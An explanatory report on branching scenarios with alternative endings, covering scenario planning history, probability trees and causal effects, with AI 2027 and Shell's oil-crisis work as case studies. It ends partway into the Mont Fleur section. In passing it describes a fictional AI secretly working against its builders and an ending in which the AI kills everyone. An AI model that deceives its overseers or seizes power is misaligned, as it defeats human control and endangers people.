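# What Branching Scenarios with Alternative Endings Claim about Pivotal Decisions

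## What is a branching scenario, and where does the form come from?

A branching scenario is a story about the future that has one beginning and two or more endings. One of the best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which follows a fictional American company to October 2027, when a committee must decide whether to keep using an AI system that may be working against its builders. The reader then reaches the words "Choose Your Ending" and picks either the "slowdown" ending, in which people remain in control, or the "race" ending, in which the AI kills everyone.

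Company strategists, military planners and policy researchers all write scenarios, many of which describe more than one outcome. A writer who splits a branching scenario at a vote, an order or a signature also implies that this decision settles what comes afterwards, usually without arguing for it.

The shared storyline is the part of the story before the split. The branch point is the moment when the paths separate, a term that also appears in the summary of AI 2027. An ending is everything the writer tells along one path after that moment. It can cover years and include further decisions by people who had no part in the first decision.

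### Scenarios and forecasts

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, searched the planning literature back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", kept 77 definitions and counted the words in them. Their composite definition is roughly that a scenario is a story or description of a possible and plausible future, shaped by outside forces, and belongs to a set of scenarios that differ meaningfully from one another.

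Neither "choice" nor "decision" is among the 26 words they found most often. Their sample leans towards one school of corporate planning, the workshop method that developed around the oil company Shell, so the absence may reflect how that school uses the word "scenario" more than how people use it in general. Even so, the usual definition doesn't require anyone in the story to decide anything, so a branching scenario with a decision at its centre is a special case.

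A forecast states what will happen or how likely it is. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* distinguishes related terms by confidence. Writers tend to use "prediction" and "forecast" for the statements they are surest of, and "projection" for less confident ones, which may rest on stated assumptions. "Scenario" usually signals even less confidence, though the situation must be likely enough to be worth a busy person's time. In *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Millett (2009), a consultant with experience of more than a hundred scenario projects, instead counts scenarios as forecasts, if "forecast" means any considered expectation about the future. He regards all forecasts as conditional on assumptions.

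The distinction matters for a story with two endings because the endings exclude each other. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their work a "scenario forecast" and give predictive accuracy as their goal. Readers can hold them to that goal up to the branch point. After it, at least one ending cannot happen, so a writer can offer at most a pair of conditional forecasts. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, if the committee votes to slow down, then people probably keep control.

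### Choice nodes and chance nodes

Suppose a woman wants to catch the eight o'clock train and can reach the station by bicycle or by bus. Which one she takes is a choice node, a branch point that someone's decision settles. Whether the bus runs into heavy traffic is a chance node, which depends on luck or on a fact not yet known. Whether her bicycle has a flat tyre is also a chance node for her until she checks, even if the tyre has been flat since last night.

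A probability tree is a drawing of such nodes in the order in which they come up, with a number on each line that leaves a chance node. The numbers at any one node add up to 1, and multiplying the numbers along a path gives the probability of that path. Say that the bus gets stuck one time in five, that the bicycle fails her one time in twenty, and that the train leaves late enough to save her one time in ten. Her chances of catching it are then:

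- by bus, 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.82
- by bicycle, 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.955

So her choice makes a difference, but a smaller one than a story with two endings would suggest. A writer who told only "she cycled and caught the train" and "she took the bus and missed it" would be showing the most likely path after cycling but an unlikely one after taking the bus.

Analysts call a tree that also contains choice nodes a decision tree. They put no numbers on the lines from a choice node, because the purpose is to compare the options. A neighbour guessing whether the traveller will be on the train does need a number there, because to the neighbour the traveller's choice is another uncertain event. Similarly, the committee vote in *AI 2027*, which passes six to four in the slowdown ending, is a choice for the ten people voting, but everyone else can only estimate how it will go. A branching scenario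 is in effect a small piece of such a tree, with one node, one path on each side of it and usually no numbers.

### From the stage to the RAND Corporation

People thought in alternatives long before they had a technique for it. *Scenarios as narratives* (Beach, 2021) treats scenarios as a formal version of what everybody does when they imagine what might happen instead of what they expect, and then work out how to bring it about or prevent it. The technique came out of war games. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, Prussian officers trained on the first formal war games in the nineteenth century, and analysts in the 1940s and 1950s adapted the method to international crises that mixed high politics with the threat of war. These analysts worked chiefly at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation with close ties to the Air Force.

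Those analysts borrowed the word from theatre and film, where a scenario is a brief sketch of the plot. Spaniol and Rowland repeat a story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested it to Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist who wrote about nuclear war. Hollywood had by then switched to "screenplay", a word Rosten thought undignified. Kahn liked "scenario" because it emphasized making a story rather than forecasting.

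In a RAND crisis exercise, the scenario was only the opening, a difficult situation to which the players had to respond. The organisers wrote the shared storyline up to the branch point, and the players supplied the rest through their actions. In a written branching scenario, the writer also does the players' part, and so has to judge alone which responses were open and where each would have led.

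Kahn also worked on paper. According to Millett, he laid out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could have very different outcomes, some much less bad than others. Kahn insisted that these paths were hypothetical and attached no probabilities to them. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener, his colleague at the Hudson Institute, defined scenarios as "hypothetical sequences of events". They wanted a scenario to show how a situation could come about step by step, and what alternatives each actor has at each step.

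Under Kahn and Wiener's demanding standard, every step is a possible branch point and every actor has options, including opponents and bystanders. No step gets special status until someone argues for it. A modern scenario with one fork keeps the sequence of events but gives alternatives to only one actor at one moment. Its author has already chosen that actor and moment, a choice Kahn and Wiener left to analysis.

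Corporate planners then changed what the word meant. According to Millett, Ian Wilson at General Electric and Pierre Wack at Shell both learned of the method from Kahn, but they used "scenario" to mean a future state of the world, regardless of the steps that led there. Wilson's team produced four such futures for the American consumer market in 1980, with rough probabilities, and Wack's produced two for international oil up to 2000, without probabilities. Leaving out the steps also removed the point where an actor might have done something else. This probably explains much of what Spaniol and Rowland found in their word count, since they drew most of their definitions from the tradition that Wack began.

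### Three shapes

Sets of scenarios come in several shapes, and people who compare them often pass over the differences. Three matter for claims about decisions.

**A forked story** has a single storyline that splits late, as *AI 2027* does. If the branch point is a choice node, the author claims that nothing in the shared storyline had already settled the decision, and that the future depends on which way it went. If the branch point is a chance node, the author makes the same claims about a piece of luck, for which nobody in the story can be praised or blamed.

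**Separate stories** share no moment of choice. Kahn and Wiener wrote an early set for *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*. They extended long-running trends into what they called a "surprise-free" projection, then used it to build a "Standard World" and eight "canonical variations". Some variations described a world more integrated than the standard one, some a more inward-looking world, and some a world in greater disarray. One had a dynamic Europe or Japan, and another had a fading Communist movement. Kahn and Wiener conceded that real history would mix these themes or alternate between them.

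The sociologist Daniel Bell, who chaired the commission behind that work, described its purpose differently, explaining "alternative futures" as "the likely results of different choices" in a passage quoted in American Scientist (1998). The eight variations do not fit that description. They differ in the strength of movements and the mood of regions, and a reader could not tell from the list whose choice would produce a given variation, or when. Separate stories still help a planner judge how a plan would fare in each world, but they do not show that the plan would bring any of those worlds about.

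**A question map** is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer leads either to an ending or to the next question. The Mont Fleur scenarios, which a group of South Africans wrote during the transition from apartheid, took this form. Whether such a map makes a claim about a decision depends on the individual questions. "Does the government sign the agreement?" is a choice node, and "Does the rain fail?" is a chance node. "Do the new policies last?" is harder to classify, because the answer is the combined result of thousands of acts by people who never meet. Some maps make no claim about causes, such as a botanist's key, which uses a chain of yes/no questions only to identify flowers.

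### The node as the basic unit of a story

Literary theorists have given the fork its most exact description. The usual starting point is plot, which *The New Narrative* (Raven and Elahi, 2015) defines as a sequence of events in time and space. A narrative is someone's telling of those events, which may leave some out and is shaped by the teller's point of view. On this definition, a plot is a single line of events, even when two narrators disagree about what happened.

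Bode and Dietrich (2013), in *Future Narratives*, add a second unit, the node, alongside the event. They define a node as "a situation that allows for more than one continuation". They call a story with at least one node a future narrative and a story with only events a past narrative, even if it is set in the future. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949 and set 35 years later, is a past narrative because its events follow a single line, and so is a forecast of the coming decade with a single ending. A children's adventure book set among the Aztecs is a future narrative because it sends readers to different pages depending on what they decide.

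The node makes openness part of a story's structure. In an ordinary plot, a character can say "I could have stayed at home", and the reader takes it on trust. In a future narrative, the author has to write out what would have happened if the character had stayed at home, so readers can examine that alternative and doubt it.

Bode and Dietrich deliberately left choice and agency out of the definition. In the film *Run Lola Run*, the same situation continues in three ways, and it is a node even though the audience can only watch. This helps to distinguish the reader's click in *AI 2027* from the committee's vote. The click selects which text to read. Only the vote is an event in the story and could be a pivotal decision, meaning one that was open when it was made and that substantially and lastingly changes the probability of the outcome.

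A node may also matter only briefly. In the Aztec book, two different situations, on pages 58 and 59, both lead to page 34. Bode and Dietrich do not call the earlier forks that lead to such a junction false, because they count any situation with more than one continuation as a node, whatever the paths do later. This rule is sensible for classifying stories, but it means that identifying a node doesn't show how much depended on it. When separate paths return to similar outcomes, which this report calls reconvergence, the choice between them matters less, even though the fork was real.

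Krzysztof Kieślowski's film *Blind Chance* shows three versions of a young man's life in Communist Poland, each starting as he runs for a train. In the first he catches it and becomes an informer for the secret police. In the second he misses it and joins the underground opposition. In the third he misses it again, but his life resembles neither of the others. With only the first two versions, a viewer would naturally attribute the whole difference to the train. Bode and Dietrich suggest, without settling the question, that the third version hints that the train was not the decisive factor. Two of the three lives begin with the same missed train, so whatever separates those two must have come later.

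## What does a branch point say about cause and effect?

In *Blind Chance*, the third version of the young man's life makes a viewer doubt that catching or missing the train explains the difference between the other two. A scenario with only two endings has no third version to raise that doubt, so the reader sees one choice and two outcomes and takes the choice to be the cause. In doing so, the reader accepts several separate claims, some of which may be false.

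### Five claims in one fork

Imagine a story about a river town whose council has to vote on a flood wall. In one ending the council builds the wall, and twenty years later the town is thriving. In the other it votes the wall down, a flood wrecks the centre, and the shops never come back. A writer who tells the story this way implies that:

1. The choice was open. When the council met, it could still have voted either way.
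2. The choice has a large effect. The town is much more likely to thrive with the wall than without it.
3. The effect lasts. The two versions of the town don't drift back towards each other, so there is no reconvergence.
4. The vote matters more than other choices nearby, such as where to allow new houses.
5. A named actor can make the choice. If the council votes for a wall, the town gets one.

A pivotal decision is an open choice with a large and lasting effect. A branching scenario's claims about nearby choices and about the actor come from how the story is told. A writer who gives the story a single fork implies that no other moment deserved one. If that fork is in a council meeting, the writer also implies that the council has the power.

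Each claim can fail while the others hold. Suppose one council member is undecided until the evening of the vote, so the choice is open. Suppose also that a flood high enough to reach the centre has a one-in-ten chance of coming in those twenty years, and nothing else threatens the town. Then even a perfect wall adds only 0.1 to the chance that the town thrives. If the national government would step in and build a wall two years later anyway, a "no" vote exposes the town to two years of risk, and after that the effect is mostly gone. An engineer at a dam upstream may decide each spring how much water to release, and that decision may matter more than the wall. Or the wall may need money that only the province can grant, so a "yes" vote would not be enough to get it built. Conversely, a wall might save the town, but a bankrupt council may have had no way to order one.

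Planners rarely examine these claims. In *Scenarios and counterfactuals as modal narratives*, Booth, Rowlinson and colleagues (2009) group scenarios with counterfactuals, which are stories about what might have happened in the past. They call both "modal narratives" because both are really about what is possible, necessary or dependent on circumstances. They argue that people who write about scenarios have mostly avoided discussing their assumptions about these matters and about causation. Historians who write counterfactuals have had to defend such assumptions because their colleagues accuse them of arbitrary speculation. In *Future Studies and Counterfactual Analysis*, Gordon and Todorova combine the two forms by asking the historian's "what if" about decisions that nobody has made yet.

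A vote can be "open" in more than one sense. In the doctoral thesis *Boundary Work in Theory and Practice*, which looks back on this research, Booth distinguishes several systems of possibility, three of which bear on a vote. An act can be possible or impossible, it can be permitted or prohibited, and an observer can be certain or uncertain about it. The bankrupt council is allowed to build a wall but is unable to, while a council under a court order to build one is able to refuse but isn't allowed to. And if the undecided member privately made up her mind last week, a journalist who hasn't heard will still call the vote open. Scenario writers are often in the journalist's position, and can easily mistake their own ignorance for freedom on the part of the people they write about.

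One way to test whether an actor had real freedom is to give them every advantage and see whether the ending changes. *Project hindsight* (Clark, Booth and colleagues, 2007) calls this kind of story a "superfactual". It tells a deliberately improbable story about the English knitwear industry, which declined between 1960 and 2000, to argue that nobody in the industry could have reversed the decline even with hindsight. Booth says the case is mainly a way to present the method, so it is weak evidence about knitwear. But the method works well for any scenario that centres on a board's decision. If a board that knew everything would still have lost the company, its choice at the branch point made no difference to that outcome, however undecided the board was.

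### Imposing a choice

Of the five claims, the one about the size of the effect has an exact mathematical form. In *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020) worked out how to use a probability tree to answer questions about causes. They built on an approach that they trace to Shafer's *The Art of Causal Conjecture* (1996). In their trees, the lines between nodes are arrows that show both what depends on what and how likely each step is. A complete story is one path from the root, where the process starts, to a leaf, where it stops, and a branching scenario includes only a few of these paths.

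Genewein and colleagues distinguish two questions that sound alike:

- P(outcome | A) is the probability of the outcome given that A is true. To find it, delete every path on which A is false and rescale the probabilities of the paths that remain. This can change the probabilities of things that happened before A, because learning about A is evidence about what led to it.
- P(outcome | do(A)) is the probability of the outcome given that someone made A true. To find it, go to the points in the tree where A is about to become true or false, force the process down the arrows that lead to A, and leave everything earlier alone.

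The word "do" means imposing the option, as if a hand reached into the story at the branch point and set the choice. The effect of choosing A instead of B is then

P(outcome | do(A)) − P(outcome | do(B)).

*Causality and Responsibility* (Shafer, 2000) has an example that shows how much a pair of endings can exaggerate a cause's effect. A farmer sprays insecticide next door to Shafer's house, which raises Shafer's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 per cent. The effect of spraying, measured as the change in probability, is 0.1. A branching scenario could have one ending in which the farmer sprays and Shafer falls ill, and another in which the farmer doesn't spray and Shafer stays well. Both endings could easily happen, but a reader would think that the spraying decided whether Shafer fell ill, even though two out of every three colds that follow spraying would have happened anyway.

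The formula does not show whether the choice was open. Because "do" sets the choice directly, the effect is the same whether the actor was undecided between two options or had only one. The algorithm of Genewein and colleagues can even impose an option that has probability zero in the tree. So a large effect is no evidence that anybody could have brought it about, and a writer has to argue separately that the actor had the freedom and the power to choose.

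Persistence enters the formula through the choice of outcome. "The town is thriving in two years" and "the town is thriving in twenty years" are different outcomes, and the vote can have a large effect on one and hardly any on the other. In Shafer's trees, paths that separate never rejoin, because he treats situations with different histories as different even when they are otherwise alike. Two towns that end up identical would still be on separate branches, so the drawing doesn't show reconvergence. To find it, one has to compare the probability of the same outcome on both branches at later and later dates.

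### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory is developing a powerful technology that has an unsolved safety problem. It can slow down to work on the problem, or race to stay ahead of its competitors. Nobody knows yet whether the problem is tractable, meaning that a reasonable effort could solve it. The chance that it is tractable is 0.3. The chances of a good outcome are:

| | Problem is tractable (0.3) | Problem is not tractable (0.7) |
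|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Laboratory races | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Imposing each option in turn gives:

- P(good | do(slow)) = (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.38
- P(good | do(race)) = (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 + 0.035 = 0.185

Slowing down roughly doubles the chance of a good outcome, from 0.185 to 0.38, an effect of 0.195. That would be a strong reason to slow down, though a bad outcome is more likely than a good one either way.

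The calculation uses 0.3 on both lines because tractability comes before the choice in the tree, so imposing a choice can't change it. The problem was either tractable or not all along, even if the laboratory finds out only years later. The nodes follow the order in which causes operate, which can differ from the order in which people learn the facts, as *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) also points out.

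Hearing about a choice is another matter. Suppose the laboratory's engineers have some early sense of how hard the problem is, so that the laboratory slows down seven times in ten if the problem is tractable and only one time in ten if it isn't. An outsider who learns that the laboratory has slowed down should raise the probability that the problem is tractable from 0.3 to 0.75, and should put the chance of a good outcome at 0.65. An outsider who learns that it is racing should put that chance at about 0.11. The gap between these two numbers is 0.54, nearly three times the effect of the decision, because the decision is also evidence about the problem. (Conditional forecasts can mislead about causes for the same reason.)

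A tree can also be used to estimate whether a different choice would have prevented a disaster. Suppose someone imposed racing and the outcome was bad. To find out whether slowing down would have helped, Genewein and colleagues keep whatever one has learned about events before the choice and let everything after it run afresh. The bad outcome is some evidence that the problem was intractable, and lowers the probability that it was tractable from 0.3 to 0.18. With that figure, slowing down would have led to a good outcome with probability 0.31, compared with the 0.38 estimated beforehand. Some of the harm that seems to come from a bad decision was therefore due to the difficulty of the problem.

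Shafer gives a reason to be cautious about a number like 0.195. His cow Bessie gives five or seven gallons of milk on a day when he feeds her silage, and three or five gallons when he feeds her hay. If the two amounts are equally likely in each case, silage adds two gallons on average. But suppose that events early in the morning, which Shafer doesn't see, have already settled whether this is a five-gallon day. Then the feed makes no difference on a five-gallon day and a difference of four gallons on any other day, but never a difference of two.

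The laboratory's 0.195 is an average of the same kind. Slowing down would be worth 0.3 to someone who knew that the problem was tractable and 0.15 to someone who knew that it wasn't. Shafer concludes that only probabilities close to zero or one are likely to survive a deeper understanding of a situation, and that it is never safe to treat the ones in between as facts about causes. That is a good objection to presenting 0.195 as a fixed property of the decision. But the laboratory has to decide without knowing whether the problem is tractable, so the average is the right number for it to use.

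### Bundled differences

A writer could turn the example into a branching scenario with two endings. In one, the laboratory slows down, the problem proves tractable, and all goes well. In the other, the laboratory races, the problem proves intractable, and all goes badly. Both endings are coherent and possible, but a reader who takes them at face value will conclude that slowing down brings success and racing brings failure. That would be an effect close to 1, about five times the real effect.

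The table shows where the exaggeration comes from. The slow path passes through the cell with 0.8 and the race path through the cell with 0.05, a gap of 0.75. Switching from slowing to racing while the problem stays tractable accounts for 0.3 of the gap, and then making the problem intractable accounts for the other 0.45. In the opposite order, the problem accounts for 0.6 and the choice for 0.15. Either way, most of the gap is due to the difficulty of the problem, which the laboratory did not control. Presenting a probable success and a probable failure as certain widens the gap from 0.75 to 1.

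Differences like the one in tractability are bundled differences, which the writer presents alongside the choice at the branch point but which don't follow from it. They are hard to spot because the shared storyline usually doesn't mention the underlying fact. A reader of the laboratory story would learn whether the problem was tractable only after the branch point, when the researchers succeed or fail, and so would naturally take it for a consequence of the choice.

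Some differences between endings are effects of the choice. If slowing down gives researchers time to find a flaw that they would otherwise have missed, the discovery is part of the effect. A reader can identify these effects by asking whether the difference would appear if the choice were imposed and nothing else were changed directly. Often the choice only makes the difference somewhat more likely. If a slowdown raises the chance of an international treaty from 0.1 to 0.2, a writer who includes the treaty in one ending and leaves it out of the other has turned a small shift in probability into a certainty. Such a treaty is partly a consequence of the slowdown but mostly luck, and a scenario can contain a dozen events like it.

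Booth describes two basic ways to think about alternatives, as branches in time or as many possible worlds. If time branches, both paths must share the same past, including the parts nobody has discovered yet. Possible worlds can differ in any respect, so comparing them reveals little about any single cause. A writer who changes several things at once is comparing two worlds, even if the scenario presents them as branches of one.

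Writers can make the bundling easier to catch by listing their assumptions. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank CFG, does this for each of its core scenarios, which have two paths each and ten endings in all. Readers can then check whether each listed assumption holds on both paths. The list will still leave out any assumption that the writers made without noticing.

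Some effects are close to 1. Shafer points out that the law has traditionally used "cause" in this sense, for an action that makes a result inevitable when it would otherwise have been impossible. He gives a near example from his childhood, when his father failed to mend a fence and had to pay a neighbour $300 for the corn that his cows ate. The cows might have had a 1 per cent chance of getting through a mended fence, but were practically certain to get through the unmended one.

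But the father could have mended the fence at any time before the cows broke through, so the nearly total effect belongs to his months of negligence. A branching scenario would need a scene, perhaps a winter morning when he looks at the fence and goes back indoors. That morning's decision would have had a much smaller effect, because he could have changed his mind in the spring. A writer who picks one moment for a story may attribute to it the effect of everything around it.

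### Writing from the ending backwards

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) remarked that "most stories are written backwards". An author starts with an idea of how things end and arranges events to get there. To avoid this, Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on, year by year.

He was avoiding outcome-first writing, in which an author picks an ending and then looks for a path to it. The method is honest, but it answers a different question from the reader's. The writer asks how a good ending probably came about, while the reader wants to know whether things will probably end well if the laboratory slows down.

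In the worked example, among the paths on which the laboratory slows down and the outcome is good, 63 per cent have a tractable problem (0.24 out of 0.38), although the initial chance of a tractable problem was only 0.3. Among the paths on which it races and the outcome is bad, 82 per cent have an intractable one. So a conscientious writer who fixes the two endings first, and then looks for the most likely route to each, will produce "slow, tractable, good" and "race, intractable, bad", the pair that makes the effect look like 1. Bundled differences arise whenever someone fixes contrasting endings and then explains each as plausibly as possible, even if that person is neither careless nor biased.

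*AI 2027* combines both methods. Its team wrote the race ending forwards, choosing what seemed most plausible at each step. They then added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and wrote it by asking what would most likely lead from the same branch point to humans staying in control. They kept the same dangers at the start, including an AI system already working against the company. Even so, the slowdown ending is their best guess at how a good outcome would come about, and it includes no estimate of how likely a good outcome is once the committee has voted to slow down.

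*Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published as the author's personal view, praises the scenario highly but finds only the race ending realistic. It says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". Among other things, the American and Chinese leaders have to take the danger of misaligned AI seriously, the two countries have to coordinate better than the essay's author expects, and an American election has to pass without partisan conflict wrecking the arrangement. The scenario branches on a six-to-four vote by one company's oversight committee, which guarantees none of this. The essay doesn't object to "exercises in hope", and mentions that its author has written one too, but asks writers to label them.

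A path built backwards is still useful as a list of requirements. If every step on it could really happen, it shows that at least one route to the ending exists and what else would have to go right. If that route needs five independent pieces of luck after the decision, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 0.03. The total chance of a good outcome could be much higher, because there may be many other routes, but a reader can't learn from one story how many there are.

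Writing forwards also has a weakness, because the resulting story may be the most likely one after a choice and still be improbable. Ten steps that each have a probability of 0.8, given the steps before, make a path with a probability of about 0.11. The essay from MIRI compares writing forwards to planning a building project by imagining the most plausible next step each time. Each step looks reasonable, but the whole plan is too smooth and too fast, because some unlikely event nearly always gets in the way. Neither method gives the effect of the decision, which depends on all the paths that could follow each option.

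### The defence that a scenario shows only what is possible

A scenario writer might answer that none of this applies, because the two endings are meant only to show what could happen, and others can estimate how likely each one is.

Booth gives this position its best support. He thinks modal narratives are most valuable for challenging certainties, and he and his colleagues describe them as a kind of "surprise machine". He finds it implausible that anyone can predict the future accurately, so he doesn't expect scenarios to do so. On this view, a scenario succeeds when readers stop believing that something is inevitable or impossible, and one path is enough for that. If a town is convinced that the river will ruin it whatever anyone does, a single story in which it survives, with no impossible steps, proves the town wrong.

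The philosophical paper *Fact, Fiction and Fantasy* argues that fiction can give us knowledge only of what is possible or necessary, never of what is actually the case. One of its examples is George Orwell's *Animal Farm*, from which readers might learn that revolutions of a certain type must end in dictatorship, but not that any such revolution ever took place. The novel describes only one revolution, so it is debatable whether it can show that all revolutions of that type must end the same way. The claim about actual facts is easier to accept, and it applies to the slowdown ending. Readers can learn from that ending that slowing down could succeed if the problem is tractable, but they have to find out elsewhere whether it is tractable, which is what most of the outcome depends on.

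So the defence is sound as far as it goes. It doesn't cover the way in which writers pair choices with outcomes. In the worked example, four combinations are possible:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Imposed slowing | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Imposed racing | 0.185 | 0.815 |

If the aim is only to show what can happen, a scenario could just as well reverse the usual endings, so that the laboratory fails after slowing down and succeeds after racing. Both outcomes are possible, and a laboratory that slows down is more likely to fail than to succeed. But these endings would leave readers believing that racing is safer. A writer who would refuse to publish the scenario for that reason must think that slowing down makes a good outcome more likely. That is a claim about the effect of the decision, and showing that an outcome is possible doesn't support it.

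A writer who wants to show only possibilities can tell all four stories, or at least add one in which the recommended choice ends badly. Readers would still learn that both outcomes can happen, but would have much less reason to think that the choice determines which one does. The defence applies only partly to *AI 2027*. Its team aims for predictive accuracy and says that slowing down is the better choice, so they have a view about the effect of the vote as well as about what could follow it.

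## Which decisions do corporate and public scenario planners treat as turning points?

Corporate planners rarely put their own company's decision at a branch point. Many use a version of the oil company Shell's method, which produces stories about the world outside a company and leaves its managers to decide how to respond. Citizens' groups and research institutes later began writing scenarios for whole countries and for the planet. The people who write these scenarios live in the places they describe, so the choices at the branch points can be their own.

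### Shell and the oil crisis

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that covered the next six years and assumed that existing trends would continue. Its own studies of the year 2000 then suggested that growth could not go on as before and that the oil market would come to favour sellers. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) described how his planning team responded by separating what was already settled about the future from what was still open, rather than looking for a better forecast.

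A predetermined element is an event that has already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences haven't yet arrived. Wack's example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. The flood will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later and Benares two days after that, so people in Benares have about a week's warning of a flood they can't prevent. A critical uncertainty is something important that is still unresolved. In a probability tree, predetermined elements belong in the shared storyline, and each critical uncertainty gets a node.

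To tell the two apart, the team asked what the government of each oil-producing country would want. They expected Iran's reserves to grow for five years and then shrink, and concluded that Iran would stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would prefer to leave oil in the ground. These decisions had enormous effects, but Wack treated them much like the rain on the Ganges because he thought each government's interests left it little choice. He wrote of Iran that "we would behave the same way". In his scenarios, a decision could change the world economy and still not be a branch point if the government making it had little choice.

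In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies were disrupted in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. In its three stories, either private companies dealt with the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. In the B family there was somehow enough oil. The team wrote the B stories to show managers how much their usual plans took for granted.

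One B story needed three "miracles". The industry had to find vast new reserves, every producing country had to be happy to use up its oil, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30 per cent chance of yielding the reserves required. If there were four independent provinces, for example, the chance that all of them would do so would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent.

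By 1973 the team regarded the disruption as predetermined and dropped the B family. They drew the future as a river that ran from calm water into rapids and forked only afterwards. The fork separated countries that would leave the response to the market from countries where the state would take charge. Wack writes that the disruption could have been delayed if new oil reserves as large as the Middle East's had been discovered, or if the consuming countries had seized the producing ones. The seizure would have been a decision, and Wack mentions only in passing that his team ruled it out.

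Shell's scenario team addressed the company's own choices at the end, as advice to managers. It advised exploration managers to expect to lose most of their concessions and refining managers to expect slow growth. The team also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the crisis came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

The crisis came in the autumn of 1973. Wack admits that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres had acted on the 1972 scenarios, and that only the events of October convinced the remaining doubters. He also credits the scenarios with helping Shell's scattered companies adapt once the crisis had begun. This is plausible, but Wack was judging a project he ran.

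### How to make a two-by-two matrix

Planners who follow Shell usually call their method "intuitive logics". Its commonest product is a set of four stories made by crossing two uncertainties. A typical workshop takes eight steps:

1. The sponsor chooses a question and a date, such as how to invest over the next fifteen years.
2. Participants list outside forces that could affect the answer.
3. They group related forces and draw arrows from each force to the ones it influences.
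4. For each group, they describe two extreme but plausible outcomes.
5. They rank the groups by how much they matter and how uncertain they are.
6. They cross the two groups that come out highest on both, which gives four boxes.
7. They work out what else would be true in each box.
8. They write a story for each box, with the key events, their order and, as George Wright puts it in his outline of this last stage, the "why" of what happens.

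Wack's earlier colleagues at Shell Française, the company's French branch, made such a matrix in 1970 from two factors Shell did not control. One axis was whether the supply of natural gas, the only fuel that could then compete with oil, would be large or small. The other was whether the French government would keep favouring national oil companies or allow a freer market.

*Improving scenario methodology* (2017) describes exploring the external environment of a large corporation as the typical application of the method. The scenarios focus on external events because managers later use them to test the company's own options. Wright draws a table with the strategic options as rows and the four scenarios as columns, so that managers can ask how each option would do in each scenario. If one of the axes defining the scenarios were the company's own decision to expand its refineries, half of the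 scenarios would contradict half of the options.

With invented profits, the table for Shell Française might look like this:

| | Little gas, free market | Little gas, protected market | Much gas, free market | Much gas, protected market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand refineries | 10 | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Don't expand | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Effect of expanding | +6 | −1 | +1 | −7 |

The four stories supply only the column headings of the table. Someone has to work out the effect of the company's decision separately, as the difference between the rows in each column. That effect ranges from a large gain to a larger loss across the four stories. Averaging the four effects would require probabilities, which many planners refuse to give.

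The table also assumes that the sponsor's decision doesn't change which column comes true. In the notation of the previous section, P(world | do(expand)) equals P(world | do(don't expand)). That assumption is safe for the amount of gas under the Netherlands, but less safe for French oil policy, which a large company could try to influence. Shell warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries about the coming crisis, and Wack's team concluded from those talks that the governments would react only after the fact. A sponsor with more influence over its surroundings than a company, such as a government, can't make this assumption so easily.

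Wack thought little of the 1970 matrix. He wrote that crossing obvious uncertainties had led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. The matrix was useful because studying the uncertainties closely revealed which outcomes were inevitable. Yet Burt and Wright, in *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, complain that planners have paid "scant attention" to this side of his work. Planners seem to have mostly adopted the crossing of uncertainties, which Wack considered only a beginning.

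When the sponsors are citizens planning for their own country, the axes can be the country's actions. Mische (2025), in *Talk, Ties, and Social Times*, describes Kenya at the Crossroads, a project that Kenyan professionals ran from 1998 to 2000. Its axes were how far the country pursued economic growth and how far it pursued democratic reform. In *Maendeleo* ("development"), Kenya pursued growth without reform and ended up with inequality and unrest. In *Katiba* ("constitution"), it pursued reform without growth and was freer but unstable. It fell apart in "El Niño", where it pursued neither, and prospered in "Flying Geese", where it pursued both.

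These axes are choices in a loose sense. A country doesn't choose growth in a single decision, and no story has a date at which it separates from the others. Later events in Kenya also resembled more than one story. By the participants' account, policy-makers first followed something like *Maendeleo*. After a disputed election in 2007, violence killed 1,300 people and displaced 600,000, much as in *El Niño*, and in 2010 voters approved a new constitution, as in *Katiba*. Mische thinks Kenya has continued to cycle through elements of the different stories. The stories were written as alternative futures but turned out to be more like phases, so being in one did little to keep the country out of the next.

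### Three questions about South Africa

The Mont Fleur project arranged its endings in sequence. Between September 1991 and March 1992, 22 prominent South Africans, including politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people, met three times at a conference centre outside Cape Town. Nelson Mandela was out of prison, and the white minority government was negotiating the end of apartheid with the African National Congress (ANC) and others. Adam Kahane of Shell led the meetings. The team began with 30 stories, discarded the implausible or inconsistent ones, and ended with four.

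Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios*, a reprint of the team's 1992 newspaper supplement with a later introduction by Kahane, arranges the four stories as a chain of questions that starts from the negotiations:

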